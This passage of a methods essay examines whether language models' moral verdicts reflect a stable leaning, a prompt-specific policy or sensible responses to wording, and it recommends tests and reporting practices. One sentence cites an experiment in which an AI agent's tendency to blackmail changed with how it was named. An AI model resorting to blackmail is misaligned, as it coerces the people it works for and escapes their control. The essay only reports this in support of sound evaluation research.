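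According to the second view, a model has no underlying leaning, only a policy, and its verdict rates for all the prompts are everything there is to know. Libert and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from situations to verdicts, or at least to probabilities of verdicts. Any system that makes decisions has one. They call a policy coherent only if it ignores changes that don't matter and responds to those that do, and they argue that none of their nine models had a coherent policy across three dilemmas.

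The practical argument for this view is that users see a model's answers to particular prompts, not its average across prompts. No prompt in the invented table has a rate of 0.55. If a company builds wording 4 into its product with "not permissible" first, its customers will get the answer "permissible" one time in ten, and a stance of 0.55 would be of no use to the company. Small changes to a prompt can also greatly affect a model's conduct. Libert and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which calling an agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected its tendency to blackmail more than removing its explicit conflict of goals did.

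Libert and colleagues found paraphrase gaps of up to 99 points, which fit the policy view well. If gaps that large were measurement error, a hidden leaning would explain little. The study also found that a model's success on one dilemma did not predict its competence on another, though three dilemmas are too few to establish this in general. The policy view's weakness is that a list of verdict rates can't predict verdicts on prompts that aren't on the list. Such predictions require some regularity across the listed prompts, and agreement across response forms suggests that there is some. Libert and colleagues allow that one could compare models by averaging over a representative set of uses.

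On the third view, verdicts do change with wording, but some of these changes are reasonable because words carry social meaning. Saying that Maria is "hiding" the affair suggests that she owes her friend the truth, and a good judge may take that into account. A change of narrator may also be a good reason for a different verdict, since a narrator's account reveals what she noticed and whom she excuses.

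Some supposedly neutral changes do seem to change the question. One of Oh and Demberg's versions asked which case was "better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving". A thoughtful person might make a different choice for themselves than they would when setting a rule for all cars. In two of the four models, this change altered more answers than a change of punctuation did (14 percent against 11 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 36 against 28 for Llama 3 8B). In the other two it altered no more than punctuation did, so the evidence is thin. Sauter and Schirmer's survey provides better support, because emotional and factual additions shifted people's answers about as much as they shifted the models'.

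Labels and order carry no social meaning, so one of the other two explanations must account for their effects. If social meaning explains the effects of wording, a loaded word such as "hiding" should make verdicts on Maria harsher. If it makes them milder as often as harsher, its meaning doesn't explain the effect.

### How to tell the views apart

Showing that averages are reproducible isn't enough. If a researcher writes 20 paraphrases of each dilemma and randomly splits them into two sets of ten, the two averages will probably agree fairly well even if the model has only a policy, because both sets come from the same pool.

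A better test first measures verdict rates for ten paraphrases of each of 100 dilemmas. The researcher then turns each dilemma into a task in which the model acts as an agent, and records what it does. The average over the ten paraphrases should predict the model's action better than the rate for the paraphrase closest to the task's text if a hidden leaning guides the model, whereas the closest paraphrase should predict better if the model has only a policy. Each paraphrase needs many draws, since with few draws the average could predict better just because it is less noisy.

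She can test the third view by asking people who have not seen any verdicts to compare the paraphrases in pairs. For each pair, they say whether the difference matters morally and which version makes the act look worse. A reasonable judge's verdicts should differ between paraphrases that people consider morally different, in the direction they predict, and stay the same for the other pairs. If people predicted the contrast between "keeping quiet" and "hiding", less than a third of the wording variance in the invented table would count against the model.

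Each of the three views may explain part of the variation. A model could respond sensibly to the word "hiding", have a stable leaning about loyalty, and favour the last option for no reason. Researchers can use the average as a summary without settling the dispute, as long as they don't present it as what the model "really" thinks.

### What a single prompt can still support

Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims over global ones, and a single prompt is enough for several of these. If a company uses a fixed prompt in its product, the verdict rate for that prompt is what it needs. A researcher who repeats the same prompt every month can see whether the model's behaviour on it has changed. One prompt can also prove that a behaviour occurs. If a model recommends a seriously harmful act in 30 of 100 calls, a milder result with another wording does not refute the finding.

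A single result can sometimes support a claim about which side the model is on, if other studies show how much prompts usually matter for that model and that kind of dilemma. The reader adds the variance between prompts to the sampling variance. Suppose a study reports 0.9 from 100 draws, which has a standard error of 0.03. If rates typically differ between prompts by a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined standard error is

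√(0.03² + 0.10²) = 0.104,

and the rough interval runs from 0.70 to 1. The model very probably leans towards "permissible". If the standard deviation is 24 points, as in the invented table, the interval runs from 0.43 to 1 and the side is uncertain. The calculation is only as good as the borrowed figure, and it can fail badly for a dilemma where two paraphrases produce opposite, nearly unanimous verdicts.

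### What to report

Readers can make such corrections only if they know how a study was run, and often they don't. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 papers that gave language models the Political Compass Test. Eight did not report their sampling settings, and six of those eight very likely used a temperature above zero and asked each question only once. Only three of the 12 tested robustness other than by repeating the same prompts.

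A report on a model's moral verdicts should include:

- the full text of every wording, including any system prompt, with an account of who wrote the wordings and who checked them
- the orders and labels of the options, and how often each option appeared in each place
- the number of draws per prompt, and the number of refusals and other unusable replies
- the exact version of the model, the temperature and the reasoning setting
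- the dates of the calls
- the verdict rate for each prompt as well as the average, with an interval that matches the claim.

For the invented table, with ten draws per prompt, this can be short:

Between 1 and 3 October 2026, we tested the model with four wordings in both orders, sampling each of the eight prompts ten times (temperature 1, reasoning off). All 80 replies were usable, and 44 of them (55 percent) judged Maria's silence permissible. The 95 percent interval for wordings like these was 22 to 88 percent. Rates for single prompts ranged from 10 to 90 percent. The appendix contains all the prompts and counts.

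A researcher who used only one prompt can fill in everything except the range and the interval for other wordings. She should say that she did not measure those two, and name the prompt in her headline claim.
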